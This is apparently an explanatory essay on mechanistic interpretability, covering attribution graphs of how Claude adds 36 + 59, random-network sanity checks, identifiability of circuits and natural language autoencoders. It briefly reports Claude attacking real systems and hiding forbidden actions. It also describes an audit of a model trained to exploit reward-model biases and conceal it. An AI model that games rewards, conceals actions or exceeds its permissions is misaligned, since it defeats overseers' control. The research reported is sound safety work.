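effect = a × w,

where a is the activity of the first feature and w is the strength of the connection between them. The input to each feature is the sum of the effects on it. Suppose a feature that makes the model say "Austin" receives 3 from features for Texas, 2 from features for naming a capital, and 1 from an error node. Texas then supplied half of the input, and a sixth came from something that nobody can interpret.

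In an attribution graph, the features are points and these effects are arrows, running from the words of the prompt to the next token. Software removes the points and arrows that contribute least. With the usual settings, this leaves about a tenth of the points and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the full graph explains. The researchers then manually group features with related meanings and label each group.

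### Two paths to 95

Claude might have memorised the answer to 36 + 59, or it might have learned the method that children learn at school. To see which features took part in addition, Lindsey and colleagues ran 10,000 prompts, one for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, and plotted each feature's activity on a grid with one number along each axis. A feature that responds to sums near 92 appears as a diagonal band, and one that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 appears as evenly spaced dots.

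The graph for 36 + 59 has two main parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer. Features for adding a number near 57 feed into a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds into features for a sum near 92. These labels are approximate because the features are imprecise.

The other path works out the last digit. Features for a number ending in 9 feed into a feature that responds when the final digits are 6 and 9, and this activates features for a sum ending in 5. The researchers compare this step to looking up an entry in a table of one-digit sums, which many people have also memorised. The two paths then combine to give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

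The last-digit feature is also active in text that contains no plus sign. In a table of astronomical measurements, it responded where a measurement had begun at minute 6 and the previous ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number was likely to be 45. It was also active in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where Claude predicted the year 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced the features for 6 and 9 with features for 9 and 9, Claude predicted 1998 instead, which shows that the feature affects the last digit of an answer.

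The researchers asked Claude to answer 36 + 59 in one word, then asked how it had got 95. Claude replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9. The researchers also traced how Claude produced 95 in this conversation and found the same features as before.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people had written. It learned to add through adjustments to its weights that made its answers more accurate, and nobody showed it a procedure. Nothing in this training requires Claude's explanation to match how it adds.

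### Changing Texas to California

An attribution graph is a hypothesis about the original model, which might work differently from the replacement model. The researchers test it by intervening on the original. In their introductory example, Claude completes the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Claude could have worked out that the state is Texas and then recalled its capital, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. The graph contained both a two-step path through Texas and a shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

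To test the two-step path, they suppressed one group of features at a time. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features also weakened, but the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and Claude named the capitals of other states. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made Claude continue with something other than a capital.

The researchers also ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and recorded which features represented California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and Claude answered "Sacramento". If Claude had relied only on the shortcut from Dallas to Austin, replacing the Texas features should not have changed the answer. The researchers had settled the labels and groups before the interventions, so they could not adjust them to fit the results.

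Some of the researchers' measurements are weaker evidence than others. When they change a feature, they hold the activations in earlier layers at set values, so some of the predicted effects on other features appear automatically. They therefore rely most on changes in the model's output, which the method doesn't guarantee.

The researchers applied the same test to a medical question, which is closer to a real decision. The prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure, and asked which other symptom to check for. Claude suggested visual disturbances. The graph included features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, although the prompt never mentioned it. When the researchers suppressed those features, Claude's most likely suggestion became decreased appetite, a symptom of gallbladder and bile duct disorders, which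 its activations had also represented.

Claude had justified its original suggestion by writing that the symptoms pointed strongly to preeclampsia, which agrees with the trace. So self-explanations are sometimes right about the steps, but accurate and inaccurate ones can sound equally sensible. In another medical case, Claude suggested asking about chest pain and wrote that the answer would significantly change the diagnostic approach. The researchers could not tell from the graph whether Claude had compared how likely chest pain was under the competing diagnoses.

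### Was Claude's account false?

Claude's account of how it got the sum is partly right. It did combine the 6 and the 9, which produced the 5 in the answer. But the trace contains no step that carries a 1 to the tens. The 9 in 95 comes from the estimate that the sum is near 92.

Claude's account also correctly justifies the answer, which is different from explaining what caused it. Anyone can follow the school method and confirm that the answer is 95, and the account would have been a good reply to a child who wanted help with homework. But the researchers had asked how Claude got the answer, and it described steps in the first person and the past tense. Read in the ordinary way, that is a causal claim, and the part about carrying is false if the trace is right.

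A defender could say that Claude was describing the same computation at a higher level, as people often do when they explain what a calculator does without mentioning its transistors. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) uses the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels for describing a machine that processes information. The computational level covers what the machine is for, which here is adding two numbers. The algorithmic level covers the steps it takes. The implementation level covers how those steps run physically, which for a language model means multiplying numbers on computer chips.

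If Claude had said only that it added the two numbers, it would have been right at the computational level. But carrying a 1 and combining an estimate with a last digit are both steps in an algorithm, so the two accounts compete at the algorithmic level.

Researchers can use a method called causal abstraction to test whether a simpler, high-level description fits a network. The description passes if each of its quantities corresponds to some part of the network and changing that part has the effect the description predicts.

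Suppose someone thinks a network adds three numbers by adding the first two and then adding the third to the result, and suspects that one particular activation holds the intermediate sum. To test this, they run the network on 1, 2 and 3, which gives 6, and on 4, 5 and 6, which gives 15. Then they repeat the first run but copy in the suspected activation from the second. If that activation holds the intermediate sum, the sum changes from 3 to 9, and the network should answer 9 + 3 = 12. If the network answers 12, and behaves as predicted for other numbers too, the description fits. If it still answers 6, the activation doesn't hold the intermediate sum, even though the network adds perfectly.

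The same test would work on Claude's account. In the school method, 36 + 59 carries a 1, while 32 + 51, which makes 83, carries a 0. If some part of Claude's activations holds the carried digit, copying it from the first sum to the second should change 83 to 93. On the traced account, the relevant part holds the last digit of the sum, and copying that should change 83 to 85. The *Polymer* experiment can't distinguish between the two accounts, because 6 + 9 and 9 + 9 both carry a 1.

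Predicting Claude's answers wouldn't reveal the mistake in its explanation, since the method it described and the one it used give the same answer to every sum that Claude gets right. But the two methods can produce different errors. A person using the school method who forgets to carry gets an answer that is ten too low, while a bad estimate could make the answer ten too high or ten too low.

### People who misreport their reasons

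Psychologists have found similar mistakes in people. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked about it directly.

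Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often answer such questions from shared beliefs about what usually causes a choice, rather than by observing their own minds. They cited studies in which outsiders who had only heard the situation described gave much the same reasons as the participants. Lindsey and colleagues' diagnosis of Claude is similar, in that Claude gave the explanation people usually give for a sum.

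In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people two photographs of faces and asked which one they found more attractive. On some rounds, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Most of the switches went unnoticed. People readily gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made, and nothing suggests they were lying. Some mentioned details, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this choice blindness.

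Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied to the sceptics in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), arguing that the reliability of a report depends on what people are asked and when. People can accurately report what they have in mind while they work on a problem, for instance by thinking aloud. They do much worse when asked about something they never attended to, or when they have to construct a reason afterwards. The shoppers had probably never thought about the position of the stockings. But someone who mutters "carry the one" while working out 36 + 59 on paper is describing a step as it happens.

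This distinction is useful for language models too. Claude had answered in one word, so it had no written steps to repeat when the researchers asked for an explanation. If it had written out the school method before answering, the later tokens could have depended on the earlier ones, and the same sentence about carrying the 1 might have been true. Researchers would still need to test whether it was, as the experiments on chains of thought showed. The comparison with people shows that someone can give a false account of their reasons without intending to deceive, though it doesn't excuse Claude's account.

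### What makes a trace an explanation

Lindsey and colleagues' study belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of research that tries to explain models through their internal workings. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the field by the kind of explanation it seeks, which has four marks:

- It is model-level, meaning that it explains the neural network and not the larger system around it. A trace can explain why 95 became the most probable token, but not how the sampling software then picked a token.
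- It is ontic, meaning that it refers to things that really exist inside the model. The ideal gas law, which assumes molecules that don't interact, would fail this condition.
- It is causal-mechanistic, meaning that it gives an unbroken chain of causes from input to output. A correlation between the input and the answer would not be enough.
- It is falsifiable, meaning that it makes predictions that an experiment could prove wrong.

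The four marks rule out more explanations than Fleisher and Sullivan do, since both accept some that contain deliberate falsehoods. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want to distinguish one field from its neighbours, and they don't say that other explanations are useless.

An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's, layer by layer. The school method is behaviourally faithful to Claude on every sum that Claude gets right, but if the trace is correct, it is not explanatorily faithful.

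All of this assumes that the network contains an explanation for researchers to find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think it does, because a model that handles new cases well must have learned some structure in its training data. They admit that people might not be able to understand that structure, but they conjecture that people can, which they call the principle of explanatory optimism. They argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if this conjecture is true. Claude's method of adding supports it in one simple case, because people can follow the method once someone points it out, even though they don't teach addition that way.

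An explanation can have the right form and still be wrong, and researchers have even given incompatible mechanistic explanations of the same network. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) therefore collect qualities that make one explanation more likely to be true than another, which philosophers call explanatory virtues. For choosing between rivals, they put most weight on three of them: simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary. A fruitful explanation correctly predicts observations that nobody had when they proposed it. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change would improve its score on

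log(accuracy) − complexity,

where accuracy is the probability that the explanation gives to the observed data. Suppose someone claims that Claude uses the school method except for sums above 90. If the exception makes the explanation fit a little better but adds more to its complexity than to its accuracy, the score falls. The formula penalises people who rescue a theory by adding an exception for each case that goes against it.

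The traced account of addition does fairly well by these standards. The last-digit feature helps to explain the numbers that Claude predicts in astronomical tables and journal references, although nobody built it for that purpose. These cases also illustrate unification, an explanation's ability to connect observations that seemed unrelated. Ayonrinde and Jaburi find that interpretability methods often neglect this virtue, along with simplicity and the search for general laws. A graph for a single prompt can't show such connections, so the researchers also needed the 10,000 sums and the other texts.

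In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue that such questions should make philosophers lasting partners in the field. One of their examples is how to divide a network into parts, where they question whether there is a true set of features to find. Some methods give many narrow features or fewer broad ones depending on the settings, and researchers have treated this as a sign that they haven't yet found the true set. But a biologist can study an organ, a cell or a molecule without deciding which is the real mechanism. Williams and colleagues recommend judging a division by how well it helps researchers understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene, so different divisions may suit different purposes. They see the same attitude in causal abstraction, which allows descriptions at several levels.

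"Claude combined an estimate with a last digit" and a graph of a hundred features can both be right as explanations of how Claude added 36 and 59. This seems to conflict with Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who hold that a network has a single underlying explanation. But they agree that the best account for a particular person depends on what that person already knows and wants to do. Whether one description is ultimately privileged makes little difference in this case, since "Claude carried the 1" is wrong even as a coarse description.

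Williams and colleagues also point out that the word "feature" can refer to something inside the model or to what that thing represents. For example, the pattern of activity that the researchers labelled "Texas" is different from the state of Texas. Distinguishing the two makes it easier to ask what justifies the label. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions from earlier work: the activity must carry information about Texas, the model must use that information, and the activity must be able to misrepresent. The Sacramento experiment bears on the last two, because the model named California's capital while the prompt still said Dallas.

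### Objections to the graph

The most basic objection to an attribution graph is that it describes a substitute for Claude. Its features come from a separate training process, and Rudin's complaint about surrogates applies to them, since they could reproduce Claude's outputs for different reasons. The error nodes make this worse, because they force the outputs to match while leaving part of the computation unexplained. By Ayonrinde and Jaburi's criteria, it is doubtful that the features are real parts of Claude, and the chain of causes has gaps wherever an error node contributes.

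Interventions on the original model answer this well, but only for the steps that researchers test. Researchers also sometimes have to set features to much more extreme values than the model ever does itself. In one experiment, they studied why Claude declines to say which sport an unknown person plays. Activating its features for unfamiliar names should have made it decline to answer about the basketball player Michael Jordan too, but this was not enough. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

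Some people now doubt that a substitute is necessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts. In his clearest example, almost none of the neurons in the last layer of an early image model were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, at least 99% were. He believes, as a working hypothesis, that most neurons in large language models are understandable too.

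There is some practical support for using neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used the neurons of language models to detect harmful text. These generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Ameisen and colleagues had already noted that their graphs can use MLP neurons in place of trained features. If neurons turn out to be readable enough, the graph could consist of parts of the actual model, which would remove much of the objection.

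The graph of how Claude adds 36 and 59 is incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published a selection of these successes. Even the successful graphs capture only a small part of what happens in the model. Because the method copies attention patterns from the original model, it shows what information moved between positions but not why. For example, when Claude gives the opposite of "small", a crucial step works by changing where the model attends, so the graph can't show it. A critical reader could reasonably say that the published cases show what Claude sometimes does, but not how often. The researchers say much the same and call the cases existence proofs.

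The remaining graph may also be more than anyone can follow. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows before pruning, and often hundreds of points and tens of thousands of arrows remain afterwards. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a person needs a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of only tens of words. The hiring model's prompt would be much longer, because it would contain a whole advertisement and application. The two paths to 95 are readable because researchers grouped the features and left most of them out. The researchers describe such simplifications as subjective, so the graph avoids the problem of the unreadable printout only by relying on someone's judgement about what matters.

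### Anthropic gives up on full decomposition as its main goal

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team hoped to overcome these limits and understand models completely by breaking them into readable components. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this is no longer the team's main focus. Over the past year, the team has moved towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It is also studying models at other levels of abstraction. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular problems and measuring the results.

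Anthropic's announcement gives as one of its reasons that looking inside models has become more urgent, and doesn't say that doing so has failed. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only its text may miss more of what it does. The company has also had to investigate cases in which Claude attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Such investigations often depend on finding which part of the situation led the model to act, and researchers can look for that without mapping everything else. Some newer tools, such as natural language autoencoders, describe a model's state in English without tracing each step.

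The rejected applicant's question is similarly narrow. An investigator with access to the hiring model could look for the activity that represents her disability, suppress it, and see whether the model still rejects her. The investigator would not need to explain how the model processed the rest of her application.

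## Explanations found in networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead Atlantic salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon* reports that their analysis found a cluster of active tissue in the salmon's brain cavity and a smaller one in its spinal column.

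The mistake was in the statistics. A typical scan consists of about 130,000 small cubes, called voxels, and software tests each one for a difference between looking at photographs and resting. The researchers counted a voxel as active if noise alone would produce so large a difference less than once in a thousand tests. In 130,000 tests, noise would still produce about 130 active voxels. When the researchers corrected for the number of tests, no active voxels remained, even at a much looser threshold. In the five journals they checked, between 25% and 40% of the relevant papers from 2008 had not made such a correction. Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credits the salmon study with changing how the field thinks about these corrections.

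*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that people who study neural networks have a similar problem. Their equivalent of the salmon is a network with random weights, which has had no training and so can't have learned how to judge a film review or an application. If a method still finds a plausible explanation of how the network makes such judgements, that method's findings about a trained network need to be rechecked.

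### Heat maps of a bird

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used random weights to test heat maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered to an image classifier. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a network that recognises objects, with random numbers in 17 stages, from the last layer back to the first. At each stage they redrew the heat maps for the same pictures, including one of a small bird called a junco.

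A heat map that depends on what the network learned should change as the learning disappears. Plain gradient maps, which show how strongly a small change to each pixel would affect the output, did change. Two other methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, gave practically the same picture of the bird throughout. So did an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using any model. Someone who sees the bird outlined may conclude that the network recognised it by its shape, even though the outline comes from the photograph.

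*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the test's result depends on the images used. Its tests included images with several objects, only one of which determined the right answer. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the relevant object in these images for the trained network and gave a visibly different map for a random network. Failing the original test shows that a map can look convincing when the model contributed nothing to it, but it doesn't prove that the method always ignores the model.

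### Readable features in random language models

Researchers have since repeated the test on language models, using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each of a model's activations as a combination of a few features, chosen from many thousands, and rebuilds the activation from them. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept. The features in Anthropic's attribution graphs come from a related method.

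In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of them with random weights. As a control, they also fed a trained model fresh noise in place of each token, so that no word had a consistent representation.

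To score 100 features from each autoencoder, the researchers had another language model read passages that activated each feature and describe the feature. The same model then used the description to judge whether the words marked in other passages were ones that activated the feature. The scores for trained and random models were far closer to each other than to the control's, which were near chance. The gap between trained and random models was larger in the smallest models than in the larger ones.

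In one copy of the largest model with random weights, a feature responded to "Stark", whether in Starkville, Tony Stark or a firm called Stark Raving Solutions. Its description was about nouns for people or entities with authority over something. Another feature responded to "small", and its description was about size. A random network scrambles the numbers that represent a word, but in much the same way each time the word appears, so an autoencoder can still pick the word out.

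In the trained models, but not in the random ones, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that we can't tell from a high average score whether autoencoders have learned anything from trained models, not that they learn nothing.

Probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read some property off a model's activations, have the same weakness. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* trained probes to distinguish positive from negative film reviews, using the activations of the language model BERT and of 100 random copies. Probes on every layer of the real BERT did much better than guessing, but on no layer did they do significantly better than probes on the random copies, so beating chance doesn't show that BERT has learned to represent sentiment. In a third experiment, on the locations of places, probes on the later layers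 of a trained Pythia model clearly beat those on its random counterparts, so the comparison doesn't reject every probing result.

A probe that detects disability in the hiring model's activations may show only that the application contained the word. It doesn't show that the model learned to represent disability or used that information to reject anyone. The interventions described earlier are stronger evidence. Swapping Texas for California made Claude answer "Sacramento", and a random network can't name a state capital.

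*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for the readability of their features, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. In a test of editing the model's behaviour, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. Some had learned a little, because one version let each feature's direction turn by up to 37 degrees from its random starting point.

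The same researchers also built artificial activations out of 3,200 features they had chosen themselves, so they knew which features the autoencoders should find. In the more realistic of two versions, all four types of autoencoder reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce activations fairly well without finding most of the features that make them up.

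### When the evidence fits several explanations

Correcting for the number of tests was enough to remove the false positives in the salmon study. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* identifies a deeper problem for neural networks, which statisticians call a lack of identifiability. An explanation is identifiable if the evidence singles it out from all the others under consideration. If several incompatible explanations fit equally well, collecting more evidence of the same kind won't show which is right.

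In the paper's smallest example, applied here to hiring, X is 1 if an application mentions a disability and 0 if it doesn't. The network has two internal components, A and B, which both copy X. It rejects the application (output 1) if A or B is 1.

Researchers often explain a network by finding a circuit, a part that still produces the same behaviour when they switch off everything else. Here there are four candidates:

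| Circuit | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (the whole network) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The usual test compares the first two columns, and three of the four circuits pass it. Preferring the simplest explanation leaves a tie between "only A" and "only B". The last two columns rule out both. If we force B to 1 for an applicant without a disability, the network rejects them, but "only A" predicts that it won't. Forcing A to 1 rules out "only B" in the same way.

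This matters when an investigator suppresses the activity that represents an applicant's disability to see whether the model still rejects the applicant. If she finds A and switches it off, B still carries the information and the rejection stands, so she might wrongly conclude that the disability played no part. Researchers have observed this kind of compensation in language models and call it the hydra effect.

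In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for multiple explanations that fit equally well in networks small enough to check exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits in it that reproduced XOR perfectly. They then interpreted each circuit as a sequence of simple logical steps, such as AND and OR, and found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit that were consistent with the neurons' activity, or about 45,500 in total.

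They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and using the swapping test from causal abstraction to look for places in the network where the intermediate steps might be. Both algorithms passed with perfect scores, in 159 different arrangements.

Counting these explanations separately overstates how much some of them differ. The paper lists the arrangements that passed for another XOR network. Two of the algorithms there use the same two neurons and differ only in whether high activity in a neuron means "yes" or "no". Other arrangements assign the same step to different neurons, so they differ in more than labelling.

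When Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden layers from two neurons to five, ties became more common and the median number of readings per network rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one reading. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because this left less spare capacity.

Nobody can search a large language model this way, so we don't know how far the result applies to one. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) reports a more encouraging finding. It tested combinations of attention heads, the units that move information between positions in the text, in six small language models. In five of them, exactly one pair of heads was sufficient for the task. In the sixth, GPT-2 small, no pair was sufficient and three heads were required. Evidence can therefore sometimes single out one smallest circuit, at least for a narrow task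 and a fixed standard of success.

### An explanation as an estimate

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, like the effect of a drug in a clinical trial. Researchers would first state three things: which questions about the network the explanation has to answer, what kinds of explanation they allow, and how they measure mistakes. The error of an explanation e is then

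L(e) = average over the questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q),

where D measures how far apart the two answers are. In the hiring example, the questions are the columns of the table. If D is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the first two columns give three circuits an error of 0. With all four columns, "only A" and "only B" each have an error of 0.25, and only "A and B" still has 0.

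If several explanations tie, researchers should report all of them instead of whichever one their software found first. They should also say how much the result varies with the data and settings, and compare it with what the same method finds in random networks. For that comparison, the paper uses

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1),

where B is the number of random networks and k is the number that score at least as well as the real one. If 7 out of 100 random networks match the real one, p is 8/101, or about 0.08, which misses the customary threshold of 0.05. The check can be cheap, since 20 random versions are enough to get below that threshold and making them requires no retraining.

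The proposal has limits, most of which the paper acknowledges. Researchers can still choose questions that favour the explanation they like, though readers could see that they had. Beating a random network is also an easy test. "Only A" would pass it, because few random networks would happen to reject exactly the applicants who mention a disability. We also knew which interventions would break the tie in the example, but in a large model nobody knows in advance where the duplicates are.

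### Can several explanations all be right?

A common reply is that a network can have several correct explanations for different purposes, like the coarse and detailed accounts of Claude's addition. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts this and says that the best explanation depends on which questions people choose to ask. Méloux and colleagues also accept it, so they counted explanations as conflicting only if they had the same goal and simplified the network in the same way.

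Some people go further and say that even conflicting explanations are acceptable if they let us predict and control the network. Physicists, for example, have two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but always predict the same results, and they use whichever is more convenient.

This defence works as long as the explanations predict the same results for everything anyone is going to do. "Only A" and "only B" predict the same result for every ordinary application, but different results if an engineer removes A to stop the discrimination. An engineer who believed "only A" would declare the model fixed while it went on rejecting disabled applicants.

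The defence can fail for applicants as well. Suppose a model rejects everyone with less than five years' experience and everyone who mentions a disability, and an applicant who meets both conditions asks why it rejected her. "Too little experience" predicts the decision correctly, so the company may offer it as one acceptable explanation among several. She would then expect the model to accept her once she had five years' experience, but it would reject her again if she mentioned her disability.

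## Turning a model's internal states into English

Even if researchers found the one correct circuit behind a rejection, the applicant would learn nothing from it until someone put it into words. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to describe in words the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model.

OpenAI gave GPT-4 passages along with a neuron's activity on each token, and GPT-4 wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to (a procedure summarised in *Automated Interpretability*, Atkinson and Feucht, 2024). GPT-4 then used the description to predict the neuron's activity on a set of passages. The description's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activity. OpenAI published descriptions for all 307,200 neurons and acknowledged that people still wrote better ones.

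### Labels with high scores and little causal effect

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues checked 300 neuron labels that had scored at least 0.8, a score reached by fewer than 1% of labels. On average, a neuron activated on only 64% of the words and phrases its label covered, and the label covered only half of those that activated the neuron. One neuron labelled "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another.

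A bad label can get a high score because of how the passages are chosen. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000", and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The score uses ten passages, five in which the neuron is most active and five picked at random. The number 2001 will almost never appear in those ten, so the label can get a perfect score even though half of it is wrong.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the labelled neurons affect what the model does. For example, GPT-2 XL continues "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". If certain neurons represent the year, then replacing their values with those from a run where the year is 2000 should change the answer to "2001". In most tasks of this kind, copying neurons with relevant labels changed the answer about as often as copying randomly chosen neurons. Copying neurons whose activity closely matched the relevant words had a much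 larger effect. The experiment could therefore detect neurons that affect the answer, but the labels were a poor way to find them.

Huang and colleagues doubt that English is precise enough for describing what neurons do. The label "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" leaves unclear whether the neuron should also respond to question marks. More than 30% of the labels contain the phrase "related to", which makes them hard to prove wrong.

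### How a natural language autoencoder works

A neuron label describes one unit across many passages. A natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, describes a whole activation from one position in a particular text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build it from two copies of the model they want to explain:

1. The verbalizer turns an activation into text. It receives a fixed prompt asking for a description, with the activation inserted where the numbers for one of the prompt's tokens would normally go. It then writes four or five short snippets.
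2. The reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. It is a copy of the model that stops at the layer the activation came from. It reads the description, and a simple learned formula converts its own activation at the last token into an estimate of the original.

Unmodified copies can't do this. The verbalizer has never received an activation from the middle of a network as input, so it writes nonsense. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start, in which they cut passages off at random points and record the model's activation at the last token. Claude Opus 4.5 reads the same passages and lists the features that a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write Claude's list from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the list. Claude sees the passage but not the activation, so its lists are guesses about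 what the model is doing.

In the main stage of training, the two copies learn together to minimise the reconstruction loss,

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²,

where h is the original activation and ĥ is the reconstruction. The reconstructor's weights change so that ĥ moves closer to h. The verbalizer learns by trial and error. In the versions for open models, it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely.

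This formula doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. In early experiments without a warm start, some verbalizers began writing garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving. The researchers therefore also add a penalty to the verbalizer's training. As Šekrst and Geld (2026) describe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, the penalty grows as the verbalizer's probabilities for each next token move away from those it had just after the warm start. This keeps the text close to the style of Claude's summaries.

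Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the quality of the reconstructions as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average of all the activations. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always returned h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If always returning the average gives an error of 0.50 and the autoencoder's error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50, or 0.70. The warm start alone typically gives 0.3 to 0.4. After full training, the autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

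### A rabbit, Russian replies and a hidden aim

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude ended the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, before Claude wrote the second line, the verbalizer's text mentioned a rabbit several times, which suggested that Claude had planned the rhyme.

To test this, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the text. They ran both versions through the reconstructor, took the difference between the two activations, and added a scaled version of that difference to Claude's activation at the line break. Claude stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one about a mouse in the house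 of a cat.

In another case, the verbalizer's text led researchers to a cause in the training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation that ended in a Russian reply, the text referred to Russian before the user had mentioned vodka, the most obvious clue. Claude still replied in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In each of the conversations that switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish, the text also mentioned the right language long before Claude used it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

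The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language, which would teach a model to look for signs of a user's "real" language. They searched the data and found such examples. The verbalizer's text had not mentioned training data, but it gave the researchers a hypothesis that they could check without the verbalizer.

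The autoencoders also helped in an audit of a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic had trained to have a hidden aim. The model had learned from invented documents that the systems which score AI answers share 52 biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit most of these biases and conceal this. An AI agent then had to discover what the model's strange habits had in common. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that without access to the training data, the agent succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with an autoencoder, and in fewer than 3% with only other tools.

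This is a large improvement, but the agent still failed more than four times out of five. The verbalizer also began as a copy of the model under audit, so its own weights contained traces of the invented documents. Its text about the biases might have come partly from those traces and not only from the activation. An auditor looking for a hidden aim can use the clue either way, but the text can explain why the model gave a particular answer only if it describes that activation.

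The choice of layer mattered too. The output of an autoencoder trained on a later layer of the same model mentioned individual biases but not the idea that connected them. So output that never mentions the rejected applicant's disability wouldn't show that the hiring model decided without using it. The information could be at another layer, or at a position in the input that nobody examined.

### How much of the text is true

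The verbalizer also invents things. On a passage about Korean historical records, it correctly said that the passage concerned the Joseon dynasty, but it also named a source that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model extract the claims about the input from such texts and check them. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, give the resulting rates for Opus 4.6:

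| What the claim is about | Share of claims that were true |
|---|---|
| The theme of the passage | 64% |
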